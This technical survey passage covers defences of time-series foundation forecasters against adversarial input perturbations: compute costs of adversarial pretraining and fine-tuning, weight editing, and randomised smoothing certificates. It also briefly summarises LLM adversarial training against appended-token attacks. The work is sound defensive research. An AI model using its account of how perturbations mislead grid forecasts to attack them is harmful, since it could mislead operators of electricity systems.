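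The computation needed for TimesFM-3 is harder to estimate. Google trained the first TimesFM on roughly eight passes through a corpus of about 380 billion readings. If it also made about eight passes through the trillion readings for TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, ordinary training took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, and adversarial pretraining would take two to three months on the original 16 cores.

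A model's total parameter count can overstate the compute needed for adversarial pretraining. Khwaja and colleagues mention Timer-S1, which has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only 750 million of them for any one token. The compute it needs depends mainly on the smaller number.

Nobody outside Nixtla can do this calculation for TimeGPT, the model that Liu and colleagues name, because its parameter count is undisclosed, according to the survey *Foundation Models for Time Series* (2025). *TimeGPT-1* (Garza, Challu and Mergenthaler-Canseco, 2023) reports that training, including an extensive search for good settings, took multiple days on a cluster of A10G GPUs. Ten-step adversarial pretraining would take two months on that cluster only if the original run lasted about six to eight days, which is possible. But Liu and colleagues were writing about retrofitting, which starts from a trained model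 and should need far fewer updates than pretraining from scratch.

The argument that adversarial pretraining takes too much compute is strongest for LLMTime, which uses general language models as forecasters. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs 350 times as much compute per token as TimesFM, and no forecasting team would pretrain one again just to make its forecasts more robust.

### Patch size matters as much as the attack

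The number of tokens depends on how finely the model divides its input into patches. Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, trained models of about 255 million parameters for 100,000 updates, with 512 windows per update. They compared an encoder, which processes the whole window together and fills in hidden patches, with a decoder, which predicts each patch from those before it. On windows of 2,048 readings, the encoder was most accurate with patches of 8 readings, and the decoder with patches of 64.

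With patches of 8, the encoder has 256 tokens per window, and the 6ND rule gives about 20 × 10¹⁸ operations for the training run. With patches of 64, the decoder has 32 tokens per window and needs about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Yehya and colleagues also report a ratio of about one eighth, from their own count of operations. Ten-step adversarial training would raise the decoder's total to about 19 × 10¹⁸, so a developer could train the decoder adversarially with about as much compute as training the encoder normally.

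The decoder is somewhat less accurate on clean data, though Yehya and colleagues call it competitive. They did not test either design under attack, so the effect of patch size on robustness is unknown. Halving the encoder's patches from 16 readings to 8 doubled the computation needed for training and improved accuracy modestly, so a developer with limited computation might do better to keep the larger patches and use the saved computation for attack steps.

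### Costs outside the multiplier

**Repeated runs.** A developer has to choose the perturbation budget ε before training, and a poor choice means starting again. Trying five budgets on TimesFM with ten attack steps would take 77 to 110 days on the original cores. Das and colleagues report that their trial runs used more compute than the final one, and that the expense limited how much they tuned the settings. If all the trial runs were adversarial too, the project would take more than 31 to 44 days. This is probably the most favourable reading of "months".

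*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) shows how much computation repeated pretraining can take, even without adversarial attacks. The project pretrained new forecasters for every year of its evaluation and used about 50,000 GPU-hours in total, including fine-tuning and forecasting. Because computation was limited, it pretrained only the smaller Chronos models and versions of TimesFM with about 8 and 20 million parameters.

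Searching on a small model takes less compute. Khwaja and colleagues tuned their settings on a model with 10 million parameters, which took a few hours per trial, and then used the same settings for all five Toto models. A developer could add ε to such a search, and each trial would take about a day. But nobody seems to have tested whether the best ε for a small model is also best for a large one. It may not be, because Zhang and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable to PGD.

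TimesFM decodes step by step, producing 128 future values at a time. To forecast 512 steps, it runs four times, feeding the earlier forecasts into each later run. An attacker who wants to distort the whole forecast has to follow the gradient back through all four runs. If training uses the same attack, each attack step takes about 16N of compute instead of 4N, the factor for ten steps rises from 7.7 to about 28, and the two days of training become 55. Toto 2.0 can produce the whole forecast in one run and largely avoids this extra compute. TimesFM-3 does too, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026).

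Decoders pose another problem during training. TimesFM is trained on 16 forecasts per window at once, the first made from one patch and the last from all 16. A single perturbation that raises the average error of all 16 may do little harm to any one of them, whereas a real attacker cares only about the last. Attacking only the last forecast is more realistic, but then only one forecast in 16 provides useful adversarial training. A separate attack on each forecast would multiply the computation needed for the search by up to 16. The developer must also keep a clean copy of the window, because patches serve both as inputs to later forecasts and as the correct answers for earlier ones.

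The basic loop needs little extra memory, because the perturbation is no larger than the window and an attack step stores the same intermediate results as a training step. Attacking through four decoding runs needs either more memory, to keep the intermediate results of all four, or more computation, to recalculate them.

**Slower learning.** All these estimates assume that adversarial training needs as many updates as ordinary training. It may need more, since the model has to learn to forecast from a wider range of inputs. There appears to be no published measurement of this effect for foundation forecasters. If the number of updates doubled, ten-step training of TimesFM would take 31 to 44 days.

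### Paying once for many users

Foundation models also change who pays for adversarial training. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, points out that this training normally has to be repeated for each task. A developer who pretrains one robust model could recover the cost through licence fees from all its users. This would suit TimeGPT, which only its owner can retrain.

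The idea works only if robustness carries over to new tasks. Kumano proves that it can in a simplified setting, where a transformer with linear attention sorts points into two overlapping clusters. For each new task, the model sees some labelled examples in its input and classifies another point that an attacker has shifted. After adversarial pretraining, a deep enough model approaches the lowest error that any classifier could achieve under attack, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. A normally pretrained model cannot reach that error even with unlimited data.

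The proof does not transfer directly to forecasting. It concerns classification, and Kumano's attacker changes the point to classify but leaves the labelled examples clean. A forecaster has no clean part of the input, because it infers the pattern of a new series from the same past readings that the attacker can alter.

But the paper also reports that adversarial pretraining can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data, and that robust predictions need more examples than ordinary ones. For a forecaster, more examples would probably mean a longer window. A longer window takes more compute to process, and it made attacks more damaging in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

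### Cheaper searches for perturbations

The simplest way to reduce the compute is to take one large attack step instead of ten small ones. *IdealTSF* (2025) describes training a forecaster this way, using the fast gradient sign method. The step size is then also the perturbation budget. Training takes 10N FLOPs per token instead of 6N, so TimesFM would take three to four days to train.

For a linear forecaster, a single gradient step of size ε gives exactly the worst perturbation. For a nonlinear model, the gradient describes the loss only near the clean window, so a single step may miss the worst perturbation.

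Kumano also cites shortcuts from image classification that reuse gradients. One of them, by Shafahi and colleagues (2019), uses each backward pass to update both the model's weights and the input perturbation, and repeats this several times on the same batch. If the number of different batches is reduced in proportion, the method takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

Repeating each batch reduces the variety of the training data. With eight repeats per batch, TimesFM would have drawn each reading in its corpus about once on average, instead of eight times. Das and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer monthly and weekly series, so this reduction would not be even across the corpus. The perturbation also lags behind the model, because the model changes between attack steps.

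Another approach trains a second network to produce the perturbations. *SIFT* uses a small convolutional network and rewards it for changing the forecast while preserving the series' core structure. Once trained, the network produces a perturbation in one pass, with little compute. If it stays fixed while the forecaster changes, its perturbations will gradually become less harmful, and the method turns into ordinary data augmentation.

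### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly. In image classifiers, accuracy under the single-step attack stays high while accuracy under PGD collapses, sometimes to almost zero and within one pass through the data. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The training loss doesn't show the collapse because it measures only the single-step attack.

A small example shows how this could happen in a forecaster. Suppose an attacker can change one reading by any amount δ between −1 and 1, and the forecast error is

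1 + 10 · sin(πδ)

The error is 1 on the clean input and grows as δ increases from zero, so the single-step attack jumps to δ = 1. The sine is zero there, so the error is again 1 and the model looks robust. An attack in steps of 0.1 would have stopped near δ = 0.5, where the error is 11. Single-step training lowers the error only at the end of the jump, so a model can achieve a low training loss by learning a response with this shape.

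Image researchers partially remedy this by starting the attack from a random point, checking the loss at intermediate points along the jump, or adding a penalty when the gradient changes sharply between the clean and the perturbed input. In the example, checking the loss halfway would reveal the error of 11. These remedies add computation, especially the penalty, which requires differentiating a gradient.

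Monitoring takes little compute, though. A developer could run 50 steps of PGD on one batch after every 1,000 updates. This adds 2% to the compute, since the check takes 200N per token of that batch and the 1,000 updates take 10,000N. If the error under PGD jumps, the developer can return to an earlier copy of the model and continue training with more attack steps.

It is not known how often this failure occurs in forecasting models. Linear forecasters are immune, but foundation models are far from linear. The risk also depends on the perturbation budget, since a larger step leaves more room for nonlinearity. Developers who choose single-step training to save money should at least test the finished model with a multi-step attack.

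### No adversarially pretrained forecaster yet

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a foundation forecaster pretrained against input perturbations. The closest work, *SIFT*, applies perturbations only when fine-tuning existing pretrained models. The costs above are therefore estimates from ordinary training runs, and the benefits are even less certain. Cost alone does not easily explain the lack of examples, since a small foundation model would need only one to three days on a single GPU. Developers mostly compete on clean accuracy, and public leaderboards such as GIFT-Eval do not score robustness.

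Despite its similar name, *RAD-TFM* (2026) concerns foundation models for tables, which developers can pretrain entirely on synthetic datasets. Its adversary chooses which kinds of synthetic dataset to generate, rather than altering inputs, and favours those on which the model falls furthest short of the best achievable result. A constraint keeps the datasets similar to real ones from the target field.

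The method takes little compute because it needs no separate search for each training example. Applied to TabPFN V2, a model for tabular data, it used 100,000 additional datasets, less than 0.1% of the original pretraining, and raised the average score by up to 11%. It could also help forecasting models handle unusual series better if they are trained largely on synthetic data. Toto 2.0 is one such model, with synthetic series making up 57.5% of its training data. An attacker could still mislead these models with small changes to the readings.

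## Adversarial fine-tuning and other repairs to a trained model

Adversarial fine-tuning uses the same training loop as adversarial pretraining but starts from trained weights. The model can already forecast, so fine-tuning only has to make it less sensitive to perturbations. Some other repairs update only a few per cent of the weights or edit a single matrix.

### How a short run differs from pretraining

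An attack step takes as much computation in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so fine-tuning saves computation by making fewer updates. Suppose a fine-tuning run for the first TimesFM makes 15,000 updates, 1% as many as its pretraining, with batches of the same size. With ten attack steps per update, the run would take four to five hours on the original 16 cores, compared with 15 to 22 days for adversarial pretraining. Even with 100 attack steps, it would take only 33 to 48 hours. The 1% is an illustration, since there is no established figure for how many updates a foundation forecaster needs.

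Fine-tuning can also use far less data. Anand and Pappas used only about 1% of attacked data on the traffic, river and births series. They evaluated each model on 50 samples, so the smallest gains in robustness could be due to chance.

The main new risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning a new task. Ordinary fine-tuning already carries this risk. *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2024) reports that TimesFM models fine-tuned separately on each dataset in the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting data, did worse than a version that skipped this step and received related series as examples in its input. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on the smaller datasets may have erased patterns learned in pretraining. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Scale Finetuning for Encoder-based Time Series Foundation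 Models*, also argue that naive fine-tuning often overfits.

Forgetting matters less to a utility that forecasts only its own load than to a developer whose users expect good forecasts for any series. The developer could mix in clean windows from many fields and penalise the model for departing from its original forecasts on them. This resembles Dark Experience Replay, which stores old examples with the model's earlier outputs. *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025) applies that method to TimesFM and two Chronos models as they learn one energy-forecasting task after another. Forgetting may also remove some of the model's robustness if a user later fine-tunes it on clean data.

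Optimisation may also be harder. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *Lost in the Non-Convex Loss Landscape* that pretrained time-series models can be difficult to fine-tune because their loss surfaces are poorly conditioned, meaning much steeper in some directions than in others. A learning rate that suits one direction is then too large or too small for another. Adversarial training adds to the difficulty because the perturbations change as the model does.

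### Evidence from foundation forecasters

Zhang and colleagues revised their study of foundation models in December 2025, and the new abstract reports that simple adversarial fine-tuning is an efficient way to make these models substantially more robust, even with out-of-domain data. This is the most direct evidence that the method works on foundation forecasters, but the abstract gives no numbers for the gain, the computation or the loss of clean accuracy. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Toward Generalizable and Trustworthy Foundation Models for Time-Series Analysis* (Zhang, 2026), reports that transferable defences can improve robustness even in zero-shot settings, but its abstract has no numbers either.

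Protection on out-of-domain data matters most, because a developer can fine-tune once for all users only if training on, for example, traffic and weather data also protects electricity forecasts.

A "substantial" improvement could still leave a model unusable. The smallest RED for TimesFM under PGD was 14.59, and halving it would still leave the error under attack at about eight times the clean error.

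The revised abstract also reports that perturbations transfer only weakly from one foundation model to another. A developer therefore probably can't save computation by generating perturbations on a small model and training a different one on them. Attackers can download a model's public weights but not a utility's fine-tuned copy. Perturbations computed on the public weights may still work on the copy, despite the weak transfer between different models, because a short fine-tuning run leaves it close to the original. Even if they fail, perturbations computed on the copy itself may succeed, so a fair test has to attack the fine-tuned weights directly.

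### A time-series classifier at CERN

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) report more detailed results for a classifier in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*. They fine-tuned a small convolutional network used at the Large Hadron Collider, where operators rotate a bent crystal until it steers stray particles into an absorber. Two monitors record radiation during the rotation, and the network sorts windows of these readings into three classes that show whether the crystal is well aligned.

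Fink and colleagues were more concerned with noise than sabotage. Their perturbations combine a part shared by both monitors, as when the beam fluctuates, with a smaller part specific to each. They fine-tuned the normally trained network on PGD perturbations that they recomputed during training. The table gives the share of 296 test windows that the network classified correctly. For the attacked rows, it gives the share on which PGD failed to find a damaging change. Each budget is the largest permitted change to a reading, as a percentage of that channel's standard deviation.

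| Budget | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 6% | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 12% | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 24% | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The gain at the largest budget is 18.6 percentage points, or about 55 windows, which is too many to attribute to chance. The gain on clean data is one window. Fink and colleagues suggest that the perturbations acted as extra training data, which is plausible because the dataset has only 1,689 labelled windows. They also say that fine-tuning worked better than full adversarial training, but give no figures.

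Their results also support perturbing raw readings rather than normalised ones. A naive attack on the normalised input seemed to leave only 9.5% of windows robust. When Fink and colleagues ran the same perturbations through the real preprocessing and checked them against the permitted noise, the figure rose to 76.7%. Most of the apparently successful attacks were impossible in practice, and a model fine-tuned on such perturbations would train partly on inputs it could never receive.

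These gains may not carry over to forecasting. A classifier's answer stays correct until a perturbation pushes the input across a decision boundary, so moving the boundary slightly can restore the correct answer for many windows. Forecasts have no such margin because any change to a forecast counts as error.

### Updating only some of the weights

Developers of large language and image models often fine-tune only a small part of the network. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank of 32 means training 64,000 numbers instead of a million.

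Freezing almost every weight saves very little computation in adversarial training, because the attack still has to run through the whole model. With ten attack steps, an update takes about 46N operations per token. Only 2N of these compute weight gradients, so freezing saves at most 4%.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, timed LoRA, full updating and their own method, SAFT, on an image classifier with 85 million parameters. SAFT trains only the weights that matter most under attack. To find them, it makes one pass through the training data, attacking each batch and adding up the size of each weight's gradient across batches. It then selects the top 5% of weights within the attention and feed-forward layers, or 3.6% of the whole model, and freezes the rest.

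| Method | Share of weights trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time per step | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full updating | 100% | 85.0% | 43.6% | 1.12 s | 6.55 GiB |
| LoRA | 5.5% | 79.5% | 41.6% | 1.63 s | 6.13 GiB |
| SAFT | 3.6% | 82.6% | 44.4% | 1.11 s | 5.58 GiB |

LoRA took 46% longer per step than training every weight, and was less accurate and less robust. Its extra matrices add only about 5% to the arithmetic, so most of the delay probably comes from running many small operations, which GPUs handle inefficiently. A developer could avoid much of the delay by merging the extra matrices into the frozen ones before the attack steps and separating them again for the update.

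SAFT used 15% less memory than full updating but was no faster, because the software still computes every gradient and then discards most of them. It was slightly more robust than full updating on this model and slightly less robust on two others. Robustness depended heavily on which weights were trained. Training a random 5% gave only 11.9% accuracy under PGD, and choosing weights by their gradients on clean images gave 25.4%.

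All three methods sharply reduced clean accuracy from the original 96.3%. That may still be worthwhile, since the original model's accuracy under PGD was zero, but the trade-off is much worse than at CERN.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on images that differed from the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, accuracy under PGD was 25.1% with full updating, 27.1% with LoRA and 28.2% with SAFT, though full updating was still best on clean images. These results suggest that changing fewer weights can help robustness carry over to new data, but LoRA did worse than full updating on harder images from another collection. The tests on new data may be the most relevant part of the study for foundation forecasters, which mostly work on series outside their training data.

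### Cheaper attacks inside a language model

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduced the computation needed for both the attack and the update. They started from latent adversarial training, which perturbs the numbers passed between two layers instead of the input words. Their version, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model and trains a small correction to these numbers at one layer. During training, it computes the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed.

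The table compares LAT-ReFT with full latent adversarial training on two language models that classify film reviews. The last column gives the success rate of an attack that appends ten carefully chosen tokens to a review.

| Model | Time per step | Peak memory | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.65 → 0.44 s | 25.4 → 11.0 GB | 14% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.65 → 0.57 s | 56.4 → 14.8 GB | 10% → 26% |

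The lighter method saves a lot of memory, but attacks succeeded more than twice as often. On a spam dataset, however, it cut the attack success rate from 29% to 8%. Pruning more heavily doesn't work. When He and colleagues removed half of the feed-forward neurons, attacks on the Pythia film-review classifier succeeded 89% of the time, because perturbations computed on the pruned copy no longer matched the full model's weaknesses.

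A third method in their comparison used LoRA and took 21 to 33% longer per step than full latent training. It also attacked a different layer, so LoRA may not be the only reason it was slower, but the result is consistent with the image experiment.

Memory is a smaller problem for most forecasting models. Weights, gradients and the state of a standard optimiser take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 3.2 GB for TimesFM with 200 million parameters, plus intermediate results. This fits easily on one good GPU. The largest Toto 2.0 needs about 40 GB before intermediate results, so partial updating makes more sense there. For TimesFM, the time spent on attack steps matters more, and only the pruned copy directly reduces it.

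The parts worth updating may also differ in a forecaster. SAFT searches only the attention and feed-forward layers, but a forecaster also has an input block that turns patches of readings into tokens, and much of the model's sensitivity could lie there. The TimesFM experiments in *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models* included a low-compute option, training only the input and output blocks, which took 115 minutes for all the datasets together. Nobody seems to have tried this with adversarial inputs.

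Latent training could be useful for the first Chronos models, which round their inputs and so block the gradient. A developer could perturb the values the model computes after rounding, where gradients exist. However, a limit on the size of those perturbations has no clear meaning in megawatts, and the model might learn to resist changes that no sequence of readings can cause.

### Editing a single matrix

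Achar repaired TimesFM 2.5 without any adversarial training. The method has two stages, both borrowed from research on where language models store facts.

The first stage, causal tracing, locates the damage within the model. The researcher runs the model on the attacked window, replaces one layer's internal values with those from a run on the clean window, and measures how much of the clean forecast returns. A layer whose clean values restore most of the forecast is a candidate for repair.

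The second stage, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix W in that layer's feed-forward block. The matrix turns an internal vector k, called the key, into an output Wk. Let k\* be the key that the attacked window produces, and v\* the output that would restore the clean forecast. The standard edit is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

where C summarises how keys vary across ordinary inputs. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C steers the edit away from directions that ordinary inputs use heavily.

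On four channels of a public electricity dataset, the edit cut the squared error under PGD by factors of 96 to 860, which is a factor of about 10 to 29 in typical error. Errors on inputs that the edit should have left alone stayed below 0.0015. Achar also reports that the same edit, without being located again, repaired the errors caused by FGSM and BIM attacks at a range of budgets, and concludes that the correction is structural and not specific to one attack.

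*Causal Tracing and Parameter Editing on Time-Series Foundation Model* (Nagabhushan, 2026), a parallel project at the same university, also traced PGD attacks on TimesFM 2.5 with electricity data, but located the problem less clearly. Restoring the main stream of values between layers recovered the forecast almost equally well at nearly every layer, as expected, since that stream carries most of what later layers receive. The feed-forward blocks showed only a diffuse peak in the upper middle of the network. One edit there cut the squared error by a factor of 26, well below Achar's range. *But is it really in Rome*, an online investigation of the original method, similarly found that causal tracing in a language model pointed to several consecutive blocks, not one. An edit can therefore work even if the chosen layer is not the only source of the problem.

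### Edits and new attacks

The defender needs the clean forecast to calculate v\*, and that normally requires the clean window. An operator who has the clean readings can forecast from them directly, so the edit is useful in practice only if it also protects against attacks for which the clean readings are missing.

The formula shows when it could. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by

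s · (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The number s measures how closely the new key resembles the repaired one. A new attack with s = 0.9 receives nine tenths of the original correction, which helps if it needs roughly that correction, while an attack with s near zero receives almost none. A clean window with s = 0.9 receives a correction it doesn't need, and its forecast gets worse.

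The edit can therefore respond to only one direction in the space of keys. An attacker who can change a quarter of a 1,024-step window, as in Achar's tests, controls 256 readings and has many other directions to try. PGD run on the edited weights would probably find one that the correction misses. Adversarial fine-tuning deals with this by attacking the updated model again at every training step.

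The tests with FGSM and BIM are weak evidence of wider protection. Both follow the sign of the same gradient as PGD, so on a given window they are likely to produce similar perturbations and similar keys. Achar's abstract also leaves open whether the attacks were recomputed on the edited model. A stronger test would be to fit the edit on some windows, then run new PGD attacks on the edited weights using windows from other dates and channels.

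A defender could add an edit for each new attack, but the edits may interfere with one another. Nagabhushan also tested how repeated ROME edits and MEMIT, which makes many edits together, affect the repair and the model's other forecasts. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues found in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* that editing a language model can have extensive side effects when the edited fact concerns a subject linked to many others. In a forecaster, the nearest equivalent to such a subject may be a daily or weekly cycle, which appears in thousands of series. An edit that alters the model's response to that cycle on one meter could change its forecasts for many other meters.

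## What robustness can be guaranteed, and its limits

If a PGD attack barely moves a forecast, the forecaster has measured robustness, which means only that one search, run for a certain number of steps, found no harmful perturbation. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no perturbation within the budget, tried or untried, can move the forecast beyond a stated bound. The true worst case therefore lies between the largest change an attack has found and the certified bound.

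For a linear forecaster, unlike a deep one, a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, so the two limits are equal. Anand and Pappas give such a formula for multi-step forecasts when the budget limits the perturbation's length, ‖δ‖₂ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They write the forecaster as a matrix that turns past readings into future values. The largest change in the forecast is the budget times the matrix's largest singular value, and a perturbation along the matching singular vector causes it.

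### What adversarial training leaves unproved

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations its search finds. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) and *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) both point out that it offers no theoretical guarantee. The search may miss worse perturbations inside the budget, such as Anand and Pappas's scaling attack, and the training does not limit the model's behaviour outside the budget.

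A defence that reduces error under small attacks can increase it under larger ones. Yoon and colleagues trained DeepAR, the recurrent forecaster that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked, on data with random noise of about 10% on each reading. On M4-Daily, a collection of daily series, this cut the error on the last forecast day from 0.321 to 0.135 under an attack of relative length 0.8, but raised it from 0.442 to 0.493 under an attack of length 1.4. The windows held 56 readings, so the training noise typically had a length of about 0.75, and the larger attack went well beyond anything the model had trained on. Noise training is milder than adversarial training, but the same reversal could happen with adversarial training. In most of Yoon and colleagues' other tests, the gain shrank as the attack budget grew.

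Protection may also fail against other kinds of change, such as shifts in timing. If a tampered feed reports the evening peak an hour late, many readings change by far more than ε, even though every value is genuine. Training only on small changes to the values does not cover this case.

Certificates have the same restriction, since each one covers only perturbations within its own budget. Anand and Pappas describe an attack that would exceed any size limit. Against a linear version of their model, the attacker sends a growing signal that builds up the model's internal state while the encoder's output, and therefore the alarm signal, stays close to zero, and the forecast fails later. One of the small models they trained had the mathematical property that makes this attack possible.

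### Randomised smoothing for forecasters

The most practical route to a certificate for a large model is randomised smoothing, because it treats the model as a black box. Yoon and colleagues adapted it from image classification to forecasters that return a distribution. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading in the window.
2. Run the forecaster on the noisy window and draw one sample path, meaning one possible sequence of future values.
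3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n paths, and use them together as the forecast distribution.

The resulting distribution is usually wider than the original because it includes the effect of the added noise.

Smoothing helps because a small perturbation barely changes the set of noisy windows that the model receives. Yoon and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They measure the distance between two forecast distributions by the average gap between matching quantiles (the 1-Wasserstein distance), so an attack that raises every quantile by 3 MW has moved the forecast by 3 MW. For one future step, as the perturbation shrinks towards zero,

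distance moved / ‖δ‖₂ ≤ (1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

Here G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast falls below r, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the bound is s/σ. With noise of σ = 10 MW on each reading and a forecast spread of s = 20 MW, a very small perturbation can move the forecast by at most twice the perturbation's length.

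More noise does not necessarily improve this ratio. For a linear forecaster with no randomness of its own, s grows in proportion to σ, so s/σ stays the same. Its average forecast over the noise is also the same as its clean forecast, so smoothing has no effect. Smoothing helps only where the model responds unevenly to its input, for instance where a tiny change in one reading makes the forecast jump.

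The theorem describes the forecast's sensitivity at one point. To cover real attacks, which have a finite size, Yoon and colleagues assume that extreme forecasts are unlikely for every possible input, which holds if the forecast's mean and variance are bounded. A forecaster that subtracts the input window's mean and later adds it back breaks this assumption, because its forecast rises without limit as the readings do. The developer could restore the assumption by clipping readings to a physical range inside the model.

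The constant in the finite version is also very loose. The proof uses the average length of the whole standard noise vector, which is about 22.6 for a window of 512 readings. Only the noise along the direction of the attack matters, and its average size is about 0.8 for a window of any length.

### The Gaussian bound

A lemma behind the theorem is more useful in practice, because it holds for perturbations of any size and needs no assumption about extreme forecasts. Take any event that the forecast may satisfy, such as "demand at 6 p.m. stays below the line's capacity", and let p be its probability under the smoothed forecast. After a perturbation δ, the probability is still at least

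Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

If an event has a 90% chance before the attack (p = 0.9), it still has at least a 61% chance after any perturbation no longer than the noise's standard deviation. Here Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, subtracting 1 leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is about 0.61.

In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack separates the noisy windows that satisfy the event from those that don't. This boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the clean window, and the attack moves the window one standard deviation towards it, leaving 0.28. If the boundary had any other shape or orientation but gave the event the same probability before the attack, the attack would lower that probability less.

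| Length of perturbation | Guaranteed probability if p = 0.9 | Guaranteed probability if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| σ | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 2σ | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 3σ | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The same bound can limit how far an attack moves a point forecast. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues show that if ‖δ‖₂ is at most σ, the median of the noisy forecasts for the altered window stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of those for the clean window. An operator who has only the altered window can't compute those percentiles, but the bound also holds with the two windows swapped. The clean window's median must therefore lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the window the operator received.

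### Long windows need heavy noise

These guarantees depend on the perturbation's total length, while a threat model for meters usually limits the change at each time step. An attacker who changes all 512 readings in a window by ε produces a perturbation of length

√512 · ε ≈ 22.6ε

To keep the guarantee of 0.61, the defender must add noise with a standard deviation of 22.6ε to every reading. If ε is 5% of the window's standard deviation, this noise is larger than the signal. Smaller attacks require less noise. The attack's L2 length is 5.7ε if the attacker can change only 32 readings, but 45ε if they can change every reading in a window of 2,048.

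In randomized smoothing, the certified change per input is the certified length divided by the square root of the number of inputs (*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, 2023). Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved for classifiers, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, that choosing another kind of noise cannot improve on this rate if the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for each input. With uniform noise, the certified change shrinks faster, in proportion to one over the number of inputs.

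The worst case in the proof is a classifier that adds up all its inputs and an attacker who raises each of them by the same amount. Many forecasts depend on something very similar, the mean of the window, though this would be a strange way to classify images. With noise of 22.6ε on each of 512 readings, the mean has a standard deviation of exactly ε. Raising every reading by ε therefore shifts the mean by one standard deviation. The probability that it stays below a threshold can then fall from 0.9 to 0.61, so the bound is not pessimistic in this case.

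Using fewer inputs is one way around the problem. If the forecaster used 21 daily averages instead of 512 hourly readings, changing every input by ε would give a change with a Euclidean length of only 4.6ε. But the model would lose the hourly pattern, which most electricity forecasts need.

### What smoothing achieved in tests

Yoon and colleagues tested smoothing on DeepAR with four datasets, using 100 sample paths per forecast and repeating each test ten times. They attacked the smoothed model itself, which is a fairer test than reusing old perturbations. Both the noise and the attack were scaled relative to each reading, so an attack of length 1 could double one reading or, in the 96-step traffic windows, change every reading by about 10%. The table covers attacks of length 1 and gives the total absolute error on the last forecast step, divided by the total of the true values.

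| Dataset | Clean: original → smoothed | Attacked: original → smoothed | Attacked, after noise training: unsmoothed → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.036 → 0.043 | 0.210 → 0.192 | 0.117 → 0.099 |
| M4-Daily | 0.062 → 0.065 | 0.376 → 0.327 | 0.219 → 0.194 |
| Traffic | 0.183 → 0.229 | 0.435 → 0.389 | 0.378 → 0.348 |
| Electricity | 0.093 → 0.093 | 0.403 → 0.401 | 0.306 → 0.307 |

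Smoothing alone cut the error under attack by 9 to 13% on three datasets but had no effect on the electricity dataset, where the noise was only 10% instead of 50%. It also raised the error on clean data by a quarter on the traffic dataset. Noise training helped more than smoothing on every dataset, and it slightly improved average accuracy on clean data in the three datasets for which Yoon and colleagues report that figure. Noise training provides no robustness certificate, though, so they favour combining it with smoothing.

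All of these figures are measured robustness, and Yoon and colleagues report no certified bound for any dataset. The Gaussian bound suggests that one would have been weak. With 50% noise and an attack of length 1, the ratio ‖δ‖₂/σ is 2, so an event with probability 0.9 is guaranteed a probability of only 0.24 under attack. With the 10% noise on electricity, the guaranteed probability is almost zero. Strictly, these guarantees don't apply, because the noise is proportional to the readings, so an attacker who changes the readings also changes the size of the noise. For positive series, adding the noise to the logarithms of the readings would fix this.

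Yoon and colleagues also designed a version for an attacker who controls only the newest readings. It adds noise only to those readings and to the model's own forecasts as the model feeds them back in. This largely avoids the problem of long windows, because the change from one false reading has length ε however long the window is. They tested it by appending a single value and measuring how far the later forecasts moved. On exchange rates, smoothing reduced the movement from 0.160 to 0.093 when the appended value was a tenth of the true one, but increased it from 0.003 to 0.024 when the value was correct.

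The guarantee for this version weakens quickly as the forecast horizon grows, because each forecast becomes an input to the next and the proven error bound grows by another factor at every step.

### How many extra forecasts a certificate needs

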